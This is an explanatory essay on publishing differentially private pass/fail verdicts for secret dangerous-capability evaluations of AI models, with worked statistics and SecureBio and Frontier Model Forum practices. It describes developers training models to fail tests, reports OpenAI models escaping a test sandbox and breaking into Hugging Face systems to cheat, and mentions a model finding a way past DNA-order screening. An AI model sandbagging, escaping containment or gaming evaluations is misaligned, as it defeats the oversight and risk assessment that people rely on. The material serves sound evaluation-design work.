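# Differentially private pass or fail verdicts on confidential dangerous-capability evaluations

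## Secret capability tests, pass or fail thresholds and differential privacy

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, things that could cause severe harm. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the usual subjects as cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, AI research, and autonomy that raises the risk of losing control of a system. In many of these evaluations, the evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, grades each response and adds up the grades. An item is one question or task together with its grading.

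According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework with capability thresholds, and crossing one triggers stronger security and deployment controls. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's two levels: "High" for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that bring a meaningful risk of an unprecedented route to it. So regulators, customers and other developers may all need to know which side of a threshold a model falls on, but most of them don't need to see the test questions.

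A verdict is the published statement that a model is above or below a stated threshold. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much a published result can depend on any one record in the underlying data. Statisticians have built hypothesis tests that satisfy this guarantee and report only whether to reject. An evaluator could use such a test to produce its verdicts, but as of December 2026 none appears to do so. Any worked numbers for a differentially private verdict are therefore illustrative.

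### Why evaluators hide their questions

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) gives two reasons for withholding a test set from the company whose model is being tested.

One reason to keep test items secret is that they may be hazardous to read. Someone who reads a hard question about rescuing a failed virus culture, along with its model answer, learns a little about culturing viruses. SecureBio, an independent organisation that assesses models' biological capabilities, withholds such material from its public reports and keeps holdout sets, which are items it shares with no outside party.

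The other is contamination. If a model has trained on the items, its score no longer measures how well it handles new questions. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare this to a student who has peeked at the exam paper. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite a 2023 case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and none of ten recent ones.

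The worry with ordinary benchmarks is inflated scores, but a developer may gain more from a low score on a dangerous-capability test, because a model that stays below the threshold can ship with lighter safeguards. A developer who knew the test items could train the model to fail or refuse exactly those. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, whose cars carried software that recognised the official emissions test from signs such as speed and steering wheel position, and changed how the emission controls ran. They point out that an AI developer usually knows when a test is taking place, so it would not need to detect it.

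### A threshold as a hypothesis test

Suppose an evaluation has 20 items. The evaluator mainly wants to know the model's underlying success rate on the larger supply of similar questions that these items represent, and uses the 20 grades as a sample to estimate it.

Statisticians treat such a judgement as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the claim that is kept unless there is strong enough evidence against it. In this example, it is "the model's success rate is 30% or less", and the rule is to reject it and announce "above" if the model gets at least 10 of the 20 items right. The level of the test, written α, is the highest probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. If the items are independent, a model with a true rate of exactly 30% gets 10 or more right 4.8% of the time, so this rule has a level just under the customary 5%. The power is the probability of rejecting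 the null hypothesis when a stated alternative is true. The power is 87% against a model with a true rate of 60%, but only 59% against one with a true rate of 50%, because the test has only 20 items.

The choice of null hypothesis determines where the burden of proof lies. In the example, a model counts as safe until the data show otherwise, so a weak test will tend to pass it. A more cautious evaluator could take "the model is above the threshold" as the null hypothesis and pass the model only if there is enough evidence against it.

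All of this assumes that someone has already turned the threshold into a number, which is hard. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm. To show that 10 right answers out of 20 meet that definition, someone has to argue that a model with this score would bring a particular kind of actor closer to a particular harm. If that argument is bad, no statistical refinement of the verdict will fix it.

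### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork and Roth (2014) show in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, the standard textbook, that totals can reveal the individual records behind them. If a medical database reports how many patients carry the sickle cell trait, and then how many patients not named X carry it, the difference reveals whether X does. The same subtraction works on an evaluation. Suppose an evaluator publishes that a model got 12 of 20 items right, then retires one stale item and republishes the same run as 11 of 19. Anyone who knows which item was retired can tell that the model answered it correctly. Sun and Reiter (2026) point out in *Differentially Private Tests of Fisher's Sharp Null Hypothesis for Binary Outcomes* that even a test's p-value, the usual summary of the evidence against the null hypothesis, can leak information about single records.

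Differential privacy deals with this by making the release random. Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and produces an output with some deliberate randomness in it. M is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets x and y that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S].

Since x and y can trade places, the bound runs both ways: changing one record can neither raise nor lower the probability of any output by more than the factor e^ε. The number ε is the privacy loss. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, at ε = 1 it is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which is hardly a guarantee at all. Sun and Reiter report that the literature recommends 1 or less for robust protection, though practitioners often go higher. (A looser version of the definition adds a small constant δ to the right-hand side.)

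Three properties follow, all of them in Dwork and Roth:

- *Post-processing*: nobody can increase the privacy loss of an output by computing something further from it without access to the data.
- *Composition*: the privacy losses of several releases from the same data add up, so two releases at ε are together a release at 2ε.
- *Group privacy*: for k records taken together the guarantee weakens to kε.

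A verdict has only two possible values, so it is easy to check whether it is differentially private. Let φ(x) be the probability that the test rejects its null hypothesis when the data are x. Awan and Slavković (2019), in *Differentially Private Inference for Binomial Data*, show that the test is ε-differentially private exactly when φ(x) ≤ e^ε · φ(y) and 1 − φ(x) ≤ e^ε · (1 − φ(y)) for all neighbouring x and y. They also derive the most powerful test that meets these conditions for counts of right and wrong answers.

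To apply the definition to evaluations, we can treat each item and its graded outcome as one record. *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026) defines neighbouring datasets in two ways: one has an extra record, or both have the same number of records and differ in one. The second definition suits evaluations better because evaluators commonly publish how many items they used. With this definition, two item sets are neighbours if replacing a single item and its grade turns one into the other.

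Dwork and Roth warn readers to check what counts as a single record in any claim of differential privacy, and the warning applies here. If five of the 20 items concern the same pathogen and the same laboratory step, the evaluator probably wants to protect all five together. A verdict with ε = 1 for a single item guarantees only ε = 5 for the group, which is weaker protection.

### Twenty items and a cut-off of ten

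An observer might already know 19 of the 20 outcomes in the invented evaluation. For example, a developer that has logged the prompts and its own model's responses may be able to grade most of the responses itself and be unsure of only one.

Suppose the evaluator publishes the exact verdict, which is "above" for 10 or more correct answers and "below" otherwise. If the model got 8 or fewer of the 19 known items right, the verdict will be "below" whatever happened on the last item, and if it got 10 or more right, the verdict will be "above". In both cases the observer learns nothing about the last item. But if the model got exactly 9 right, the last item determines the verdict, so the observer can infer its outcome with certainty.

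The chance that exactly 9 of the 19 items are answered correctly depends on the model. It is about 18% for a model that gets half of such items right and less than 1% for one that gets three quarters right. Moving the cut-off only changes where the leak occurs. Dwork and Roth argue that any rule without randomness that can return more than one answer has this problem. If two datasets produce different answers, changing one into the other a record at a time must change the answer at some step. An observer who knows that the data are either the dataset just before that step or the one just after it can tell which from the answer.

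To randomize the verdict, the evaluator adds a random whole number, which can be positive, negative or zero, to the count before comparing it with 10. At ε = 1 this number is 0 with probability 46%, +1 or −1 with probability 17% each, and +2 or −2 with about 6% each. Each further step away from 0 is less likely by a factor of e. Sun and Reiter call this the Geometric mechanism. Swapping one item changes the true count by at most 1, so the probability of any noisy count changes by at most a factor of e. The verdict depends only on the noisy count, so by post-processing the same bound holds for the verdict.

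| Items correct, of 20 | Exact verdict is "above" | Noisy verdict is "above" (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 0.5% |
| 8 | never | 9.9% |
| 9 | never | 26.9% |
| 10 | always | 73.1% |
| 11 | always | 90.1% |
| 12 | always | 96.4% |
| 15 | always | 99.8% |

The observer who knows that the model got 9 of the other 19 items right will see a noisy verdict of "above" with probability 73.1% if the last item is correct and 26.9% if it is wrong. The ratio of these probabilities is e, the most that the definition allows when ε = 1. If the observer initially thought the last item was 50% likely to be correct, seeing "above" should raise that to 73%, whereas the exact verdict would raise it to 100%. An observer who started at 90% would move to 96%. With ε = 0.1, the observer who started at 50% would only reach 52.5%.

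Every ε-differentially private release limits how far the odds on one record can shift for an observer who already knows all the others. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, explain that the original paper on differential privacy was written with this observer in mind, one with "informed beliefs". *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) traces the limit through the later literature. The limit can also be stated in terms of hypothesis tests. Suppose the observer tests the null hypothesis that the model got the last item wrong. Kasiviswanathan and Smith cite a theorem of Wasserman and Zhou that, if the records are independent, the power of any such test is at most e^ε times its level. At ε = 1 and a level of 5%, the power is at most 13.6%, so the observer would miss a correct answer at least 86% of the time.

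The noise makes the verdict less accurate. If the cut-off stays the same, a model whose true success rate is 30% gets the verdict "above" 7.7% of the time instead of 4.8%, which exceeds the 5% level. Raising the cut-off for the noisy count to 11 lowers this rate to 3.6%, but the power against a model with a true rate of 60% falls from 87% to 73%. The optimal test would recover some of the lost power, but not all of it with only 20 items.

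Even an exact verdict can reveal only which items the model got right or wrong, because the text of the items never enters it. The verdict settles a grade for certain only for someone who already knows at least 9 of the others, but it can settle several at once. For example, an observer who knows of 9 right answers and then sees "below" learns that the model got the other 11 items wrong. Such grades are nearly useless to a stranger who has never seen the questions. They are more useful to a developer who has the prompts and responses on file, because they show which responses were correct, and the evaluator wanted to keep that secret. The privacy losses also add up when the evaluator reuses the same items for verdict after verdict.

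### Three routes by which items get out

Information about test items can leak in three ways, through the published verdict, the report that accompanies it, or the model's host. The report and the host can both reveal whole questions.

A developer can obtain the test items before any verdict exists, because outside evaluators usually reach a proprietary model through an interface that its developer runs. Truong and colleagues stress that every call has to carry the full text of the item, which the developer can log. Some developers offer "zero data retention", a promise to keep no record of what customers send, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether external evaluations run under such terms, or whether anyone could verify that a developer was keeping to them.

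A dispute in 2026 shows how much evaluators care about keeping their questions private. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it introduced a rule that it keeps prompts and responses for at least 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known series of abstract reasoning puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 rather than hand over its private questions. By September, when the 5.1 models were out, Anthropic was offering customers an arrangement equivalent to zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. The ARC puzzles are harmless, but a test question about nerve agents would reach the developer in the same way.

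ARC Prize separates a "semi-private" set, which is exposed to commercial models, from a private set that only a few trusted parties can access. It compares scores on the semi-private set with scores on public puzzles, and if the gap narrows over time, the semi-private set may have leaked. This comparison detects leaks after they happen. To prevent them, Isaac and colleagues piloted an evaluation inside an enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts its memory and can prove which software it runs. Adding noise to the verdict would not prevent such a leak, because the host would already have seen the prompts.

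The published report can also expose what the verdict protects, because a bare verdict is hard to trust and evaluators therefore describe what they did. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) gives the example of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, which described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons so briefly that readers could make little of the result. It recommends publishing a single example question, with any dangerous content redacted. *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives similar advice and suggests redacting details such as the name of the virus. Deciding what to redact takes expert judgement, and differential privacy does not help with that decision.

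The report can also remove the verdict's privacy protection if it gives the model's exact accuracy. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that public reports state a model's accuracy on the benchmarks used, but an exact accuracy figure is equivalent to an exact count of correct answers, and no finite ε covers its release. If an evaluator publishes a randomized "above" next to "52% correct", the noise protects nothing. The evaluator can still publish the cut-off, the value of ε and the method of adding noise, because the guarantee does not rely on keeping them secret. This fits fairly well with the compromise that Truong and colleagues propose for benchmarks in general, which is to hide the content and publish the design, although they would also hide scoring thresholds.

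Theft is a separate danger. Differential privacy does not necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server, according to slides introducing the draft of NIST's *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*. CSIS reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their test environment, broke into systems of the AI company Hugging Face and took solutions that helped them cheat.

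### The finding stays visible

Differential privacy hides the contribution of each record but not the overall conclusion. In the textbook example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums, but Dwork and Roth do not count this harm as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the insurer would have raised them whether or not that smoker took part. Likewise, a model that gets 18 of the 20 items right will receive the verdict "above" more than 99.9% of the time at ε = 1, and readers will rightly infer that it could probably answer another question of the same kind.

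For a dangerous capability, that inference may be the most sensitive part of the evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum generally favours publishing high-level findings, except those that confirm a specific new biological threat or an exploitable weakness in a model. A published verdict of "above the threshold" could also point a malicious reader to the model most worth trying.

Adding more noise is a poor way to hide the finding itself. To blur the difference between a model that answers all 20 items correctly and one that answers none, the guarantee has to cover the 20 items as a group, with a privacy loss of 20ε. Keeping that total down to 1 means setting ε to 0.05, and the verdict is then "above" 70% of the time for the first model and 31% of the time for the second. Such a verdict is too unreliable to base a deployment decision on. An evaluator who needs to keep the finding from some readers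 has to control who receives the verdict.

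## How SecureBio and the Frontier Model Forum limit disclosure without added noise

Evaluators today protect their tests mostly by controlling who sees what. They keep test items on their own machines, bind developers by contract, publish averages and cut dangerous details from their reports. A differentially private verdict is worth its loss of statistical power only if it prevents disclosures that these methods don't.

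### SecureBio's rules for its own tests

SecureBio published its principles for model assessment in 2026. Its private tests contain the secret holdout items and items that it runs on behalf of developers and others. It gives companies no solutions or scoring information for the latter. It reports a model's performance only as overall summary statistics, so that developers can't optimize for particular tasks. Its terms also forbid companies from training on any part of a test.

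A company could still break its contract, so SecureBio regularly compares each model's score on the holdout items with its score on the rest. A model should do suspiciously well on the other items if it has trained on them, or suspiciously badly if it has learned to fail them.

This check needs many items to work well. Suppose a hypothetical test has 50 holdout items and 200 others, and a model's true success rate is 60% on both sets. The gap between the two scores has a standard error of 7.7 percentage points, so it must reach about 15 points to be significant at the 5% level. If a developer had lowered the model's success rate on the 200 items to 50% by training it to fail some of them, a single comparison would detect this only about a quarter of the time. Comparing other developers' models on both sets helps, because it shows whether the holdout items are simply easier.

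SecureBio also puts canary strings in its tests and checks whether tasks have leaked publicly. A canary string is a sequence of characters that would not occur elsewhere by accident. If it turns up on a website, or if a model can recite it, the test has probably leaked. This check can fail if someone paraphrases a question or deletes the string.

SecureBio decides what is too hazardous for its public reports by consulting outside experts or by using the refusal set of BioTIER, a test of whether models refuse high-risk biology prompts. Developers see the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but have no authority to remove unfavourable results. When SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions.

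SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* shows the rules in use. OpenAI released that model to a limited group of organisations in June 2026. SecureBio reports that the model averaged 68% over at least ten runs on World-Class Bio, a test of knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. This was about nine points more than GPT-5.5. SecureBio also states that OpenAI had switched off its biological content filters for the tests, and that some tests used a variant without learned refusals. That variant reliably found a known way to get past a commercial program that screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. In the summary, SecureBio names neither the method nor the program, but says the method would be inconvenient in practice.

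These rules protect grades only when SecureBio does the grading. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company ran most of the evaluations in-house, including two tests from SecureBio, one of them the Virology Capabilities Test. To grade its own model's responses, a developer needs the answer key or a tool that applies it. Either way, it can see every grade, however much noise is added to the published verdict.

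### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Frontier Model Forum's March 2025 brief on reporting biological safety evaluations sorts the contents of an evaluation by how widely they should circulate. The Forum's *Publications* page, which includes briefs up to July 2026, still lists it.

| Tier | Who receives it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, scientific domain, high-level methods, methods and results for public benchmarks, participant profile, study limitations; *models tested, task examples, analysis methodology, key high-level findings* |
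| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, researchers and other developers | In-depth methods; *fully specified threat models, detailed analysis, high-level model enhancements* |
| 3 | Parties responsible for guarding against the model's risks, such as its developer | Training data, private datasets; *specific model vulnerabilities* |

The contents in italics may belong to different tiers depending on the results. For example, a report normally names the models tested. But if the evaluation finds an exploitable weakness that could significantly raise biological risk, the Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving out the model's name unless the model is already public. Details of a weakness can circulate more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as twelve months.

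The Forum's tiers are meant to keep hazardous knowledge from malicious members of the public. They let model developers receive private datasets when the information bears on their decisions. SecureBio also wants to keep hazardous knowledge from malicious people, but its rules treat the developer as someone who might game the test. A noisy verdict would mainly help prevent that gaming.

### What readers can infer from silence

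The Forum's brief reports that some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous capability. In that case, the evaluation has found little that could cause harm, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, researchers may choose to publish little more than an overall risk level.

This is a sensible way to protect hazardous details, but it also makes missing details informative. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. Suppose also that developers publish detailed results 90% of the time when a model stays below the threshold and 30% of the time when it crosses. Silence is then seven times as likely after a crossing, so a reader who finds no details should raise the estimate from 20% to 64%. If developers always published when a model stayed below the threshold and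 never when it crossed, a reader who found no details could be certain that the model had crossed.

The same thing can happen inside a report. If a developer usually gives scores for five tests and this time gives only four, readers will wonder about the fifth. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Anthropic says that some thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations are too sensitive to publish. It shared the complete assessment with its outside testing partners, an arrangement similar to the Forum's second tier.

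A developer can avoid giving hints by deciding what to publish before it sees the results. It could commit to releasing only a pass or fail verdict, whatever the outcome, or to releasing nothing. Differential privacy can't replace this commitment because it leaves the overall finding visible.

### Nuclear tests and synthetic prompts

Anthropic follows a fixed rule of this kind for nuclear weapons. Since 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, has tested Claude models for nuclear and radiological risks. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the company believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

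Anthropic runs no nuclear evaluations itself and does not publish the NNSA's results. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so in this case the developer receives a summary and the government evaluator keeps the test. Because Anthropic withholds these results as a matter of policy, readers can infer very little from their absence, but they also can't judge how well the model did.

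However, high-level metrics were not enough to build a safeguard. After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with the company. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, which the company and the agency announced in August 2025 (Axios, *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, 2025).

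Anthropic and the NNSA still had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA couldn't hand over classified material, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. So Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds of synthetic ones, some concerning and some benign. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked that the scores matched the right labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the cycle. In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones.

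Because the prompts were synthetic, both sides could see them all, and nobody had to hide a grade. But synthetic prompts tend to be clearer than real ones. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the deployed classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about current affairs. A further step, which summarized several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

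A capability evaluator could use stand-ins in the same way, asking harmless questions that require similar skills. The evaluator would have to show that success on the stand-ins predicts success on the dangerous questions they replace, and for nuclear weapons that evidence is likely to be classified. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* lists evaluations without sensitive or classified information as future work. It also warns that developers who lack realistic information about threats will struggle to design good tests and set meaningful thresholds.

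### Counting the bits in a verdict

Evaluators have several ways to protect their items, so a sceptic could reasonably say that noise only adds error. The best argument for this view is a calculation of how little information a verdict contains.

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A result with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits on average. A pass or fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. An exact score on n items can be any whole number from 0 to n, so it has n + 1 possible values and carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits.

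| Published result | Possible values | Most bits, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 2 | 1 |
| Exact score on 20 items | 21 | 4.4 |
| Exact score on 33 items | 34 | 5.1 |
| Exact score on 300 items | 301 | 8.2 |
| Whole-number percentage | 101 | 6.7 |

By comparison, a 1,000-character question takes very roughly 1,000 bits to store, even with excellent compression. In any case, the question's text is never part of the score.

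Most of the grades for individual items also stay hidden. If a model gets 10 of 20 items right, any of 184,756 different sets of 10 items could have produced that score. The questions are more likely to leak through theft or logged prompts than through the score, so on this argument evaluators should focus on security and contracts and publish the exact verdict.

I think this argument succeeds for the text of the items, but it is weaker for the grades.

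The limits in the table are averages over all possible results, and an unusual result can reveal much more. For example, a score of 20 out of 20 reveals all 20 grades. A real example comes from a SecureBio test that asks a model to design DNA fragments for ten pathogens that will assemble correctly and also get past screening. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 states that no model managed both, which reveals the overall grade for all ten pathogens.

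A single grade can also reveal more to a developer than one bit suggests. For example, a question might ask the model to mark five statements as true or false and give credit only if all five are right, which leaves 32 possible answers. A developer that has logged its model's answer and learns that it was correct has the complete solution, which SecureBio's rules are supposed to keep from it. Learning that the answer was wrong rules out only one of the 32.

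### Recovering a grade by subtraction

Summary statistics are supposed to stop a developer from finding out single grades. But the subtraction that exposed the retired item when 12 of 20 became 11 of 19 works on any two exact averages of this kind. Let x₁ to xₙ be the grades on n items, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Suppose the evaluator publishes the average A over all n items, and later the average B over the same responses without the last item. Then

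n · A = x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁ + xₙ

(n − 1) · B = x₁ + … + xₙ₋₁

and subtracting the second line from the first leaves xₙ, the grade on the missing item. The reader needs none of the other grades for this.

For example, Claude Opus 4 beat human experts on 17 of the 33 questions (51.5%) in Anthropic's private set on biological weapons. If Anthropic had later removed one question and published a corrected score of 50% (16 of 32), readers could have inferred that the model beat the experts on that question. A corrected score of 53.1% (17 of 32) would have shown that it did not.

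If the evaluator replaces the item instead of removing it, the old total minus the new total equals the old item's grade minus the new item's grade. A difference of +1 means the model got the old item right and the new one wrong, and −1 means the reverse. If the totals are equal, the reader learns only that the two grades are the same.

Rounding helps when there are many items. With 33 items, each is worth three percentage points, so removing one still reveals its grade even when scores are rounded to whole percentages. With 300 items, each is worth a third of a point, and removing one usually leaves the rounded score unchanged. But if the score rises from 68% to 69%, the model must have had exactly 205 of the 300 right and got the removed item wrong. Like an exact threshold, rounding protects a grade well at most scores but not at all at the boundary.

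Combining several rounded figures can also reveal the makeup of a test. Anthropic reported that its nuclear classifier caught 94.8% of harmful prompts, flagged no harmless ones and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt, and dividing the overall error rate of 3.8% by the miss rate of 5.2% shows that about 73% of the prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. If the percentages cover all of them, the smallest numbers that fit are 12 misses among about 230 harmful prompts. This does no harm here because the prompts were synthetic, but the same arithmetic works on a confidential test.

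An evaluator could refuse to publish averages over overlapping sets. That would be awkward for SecureBio, which promises to publish errata when it finds mistakes, because the original and corrected scores would be averages over overlapping sets. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) and the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* call for fuller reporting, which could also lead evaluators to publish more overlapping figures.

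The subtraction is exact only if both averages come from the same responses. If the evaluator runs the model again for the second average, some answers will change by chance, and these changes can easily shift the average more than the one missing grade does. However, nobody chooses the size of this noise, and evaluators reduce it when they average over ten or more runs to get a more accurate score.

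Deliberate noise has a known size. Suppose the evaluator adds a separate random whole number to each of the two totals, using ε = 1 each time. The missing item affects only the first total, so a reader who initially thought its grade was equally likely to be right or wrong can become at most 73% sure, even after seeing both releases and knowing every other grade. The other items affect both totals, so each has a privacy loss of 2. On a 33-item test, the noise would change each total by at most two items, or about six percentage points, 93% of the time.

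## One verdict on a few hundred questions: the Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks AI models to troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio built it with the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and several developers quote its results when they assess biological risk. It has a few hundred items, and each answer is either right or wrong. Awan and Slavković worked out the most powerful private test for this kind of data, so the VCT is a good example for showing how their test works and what its drawbacks are.

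SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited them in a double-blind process, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image. They cover methods with both beneficial and harmful uses, but SecureBio left out a small portion of material it judged too hazardous. A revised version from July 2026 has 279 questions, 107 of them text-only, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

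Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model has to select all the correct ones and no others. If Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selects, then its accuracy on N questions is

Accuracy = (1/N) · (number of questions i with Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ).

There is no partial credit. Someone ticking statements at random would get a question with four statements right once in 16 tries, and one with ten statements right once in 1,024. Virologists averaged only 22.1%, even though SecureBio gave each of them questions from their own declared areas of expertise. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), experts taking tests in this format usually have 15 to 30 minutes per question and can use any resources except language models and colleagues.

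According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist dates to February 2024. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 and found that it outperformed every expert who had taken the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 lists even higher scores.

| Model | Version of the test | Score | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 322 questions | 43.8% | SecureBio |
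| GPT-5.5, pre-release | 322 questions | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| Beam | 107 text-only questions | 52% | Reflection AI |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 text-only questions | 56.4% | Reflection AI |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's updated setup | 55% | Anthropic |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic's updated setup | 58% | Anthropic |

Anthropic calls a score "notable" if it reaches the expert average of 22.1%. That threshold is clear, but it depends on the choice of baseline. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers two open models from OpenAI, reports an average human score of 40% on 350 held-out virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio. On a 300-item test, raising the threshold from 22.1% to 40% would move it by 54 items, which is more than any privacy noise that anyone would seriously propose.

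Noise would also not have protected the grades behind the scores in the table. Anthropic and Reflection AI ran the test themselves and could see every grade, and SecureBio publishes exact scores for all the models it evaluates on its dashboard. The calculations below are therefore an illustration. They assume that SecureBio keeps a set of 100 or 300 such questions to itself, close to the sizes of the text-only and full versions, runs and grades them once, and publishes only a differentially private verdict.

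The grades are worth hiding here because a developer that learns its model's logged answer was right then knows the whole solution to that question, as in the earlier example with five statements.

### How fast the probability of "above" can rise

Suppose the evaluator presumes that a model is below the threshold and announces "above" only on strong evidence. Let x be the number of correct answers out of n, and let φ(x) be the probability that the evaluator announces "above" given x.

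Awan and Slavković prove that a test gains nothing from looking at which items the model got right, rather than just how many, if the order of the items carries no information. Averaging any private test's rejection probabilities over every possible ordering of the items gives a test that is still private, has the same power, and depends only on the count. The test can therefore be specified by n + 1 rejection probabilities, φ(0) to φ(n), one for each possible count.

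Changing one item changes the count by at most 1. The test is therefore ε-differentially private exactly when four inequalities hold for every x from 1 to n:

φ(x) ≤ e^ε · φ(x − 1)

φ(x − 1) ≤ e^ε · φ(x)

1 − φ(x) ≤ e^ε · (1 − φ(x − 1))

1 − φ(x − 1) ≤ e^ε · (1 − φ(x))

For 300 items, that makes 1,200 inequalities, but half of them hardly matter. The middle two only stop φ from falling too fast as the count increases, and no sensible evaluator wants it to fall at all. The top and bottom ones limit how fast φ can rise.

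A good test should almost never announce "above" at low counts and almost always at high ones. So Awan and Slavković let φ rise as fast as the inequalities allow. Solving the bottom inequality for φ(x) and taking whichever limit is tighter gives

φ(x) = min{ e^ε · φ(x − 1), 1 − e^−ε · (1 − φ(x − 1)) }.

Each additional correct answer multiplies the probability of an "above" verdict by e^ε until that probability passes 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1. After that, each additional correct answer divides the probability of a "below" verdict by e^ε.

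Here is the result for 100 items at ε = 1, with a threshold of 50% and a level of 5%:

| Items correct, of 100 | Probability of "above" |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.009% |
| 56 | 3.6% |
| 57 | 9.8% |
| 58 | 26.7% |
| 59 | 72.7% |
| 60 | 89.9% |
| 61 | 96.3% |
| 65 | 99.9% |

The probability of "above" grows by a factor of 2.7 from 57 to 58 and again from 58 to 59. From 59 onwards, the probability of "below" shrinks by the same factor, from 27.3% to 10.1% to 3.7%.

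It never reaches zero. Suppose φ(x) were exactly 1 at some count. The bottom inequality would then force 1 − φ(x − 1) to be 0, so φ(x − 1) would also be 1, and so on down to φ(0). A private test that is certain to announce "above" for one model must do so for every model, including one that got everything wrong. The same argument runs the other way for a probability of 0. (The looser definition with the small constant δ does allow certainty at extreme counts.)

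On 100 items at ε = 1, the test would miss a perfect score less than once in a quintillion tries, which is negligible. At ε = 0.1 it would miss one 3.8% of the time, which a regulator might reasonably find hard to accept.

### Tulap noise and the cut-off

Nobody has to calculate the recurrence to run the test. Awan and Slavković (2018), in *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data*, show that it is equivalent to adding random noise N to the number correct and comparing the sum with a cut-off m. They call the noise distribution "Truncated-Uniform-Laplace", or Tulap. To draw from it:

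1. Toss a coin that lands heads with probability 1 − e^−ε, and count the tails before the first head.
2. Do this again, and subtract the second count from the first.
3. Add a random fraction between −½ and ½, with every value in that range equally likely.

The first two steps produce the whole-number noise from the earlier example with 20 items. ("Truncated" in the name refers to cutting off the ends of the distribution, which happens only with the looser definition.) If F(t) is the probability that N is at most t, then the probability that x + N reaches m is F(x − m). Awan and Slavković prove that these values satisfy the recurrence.

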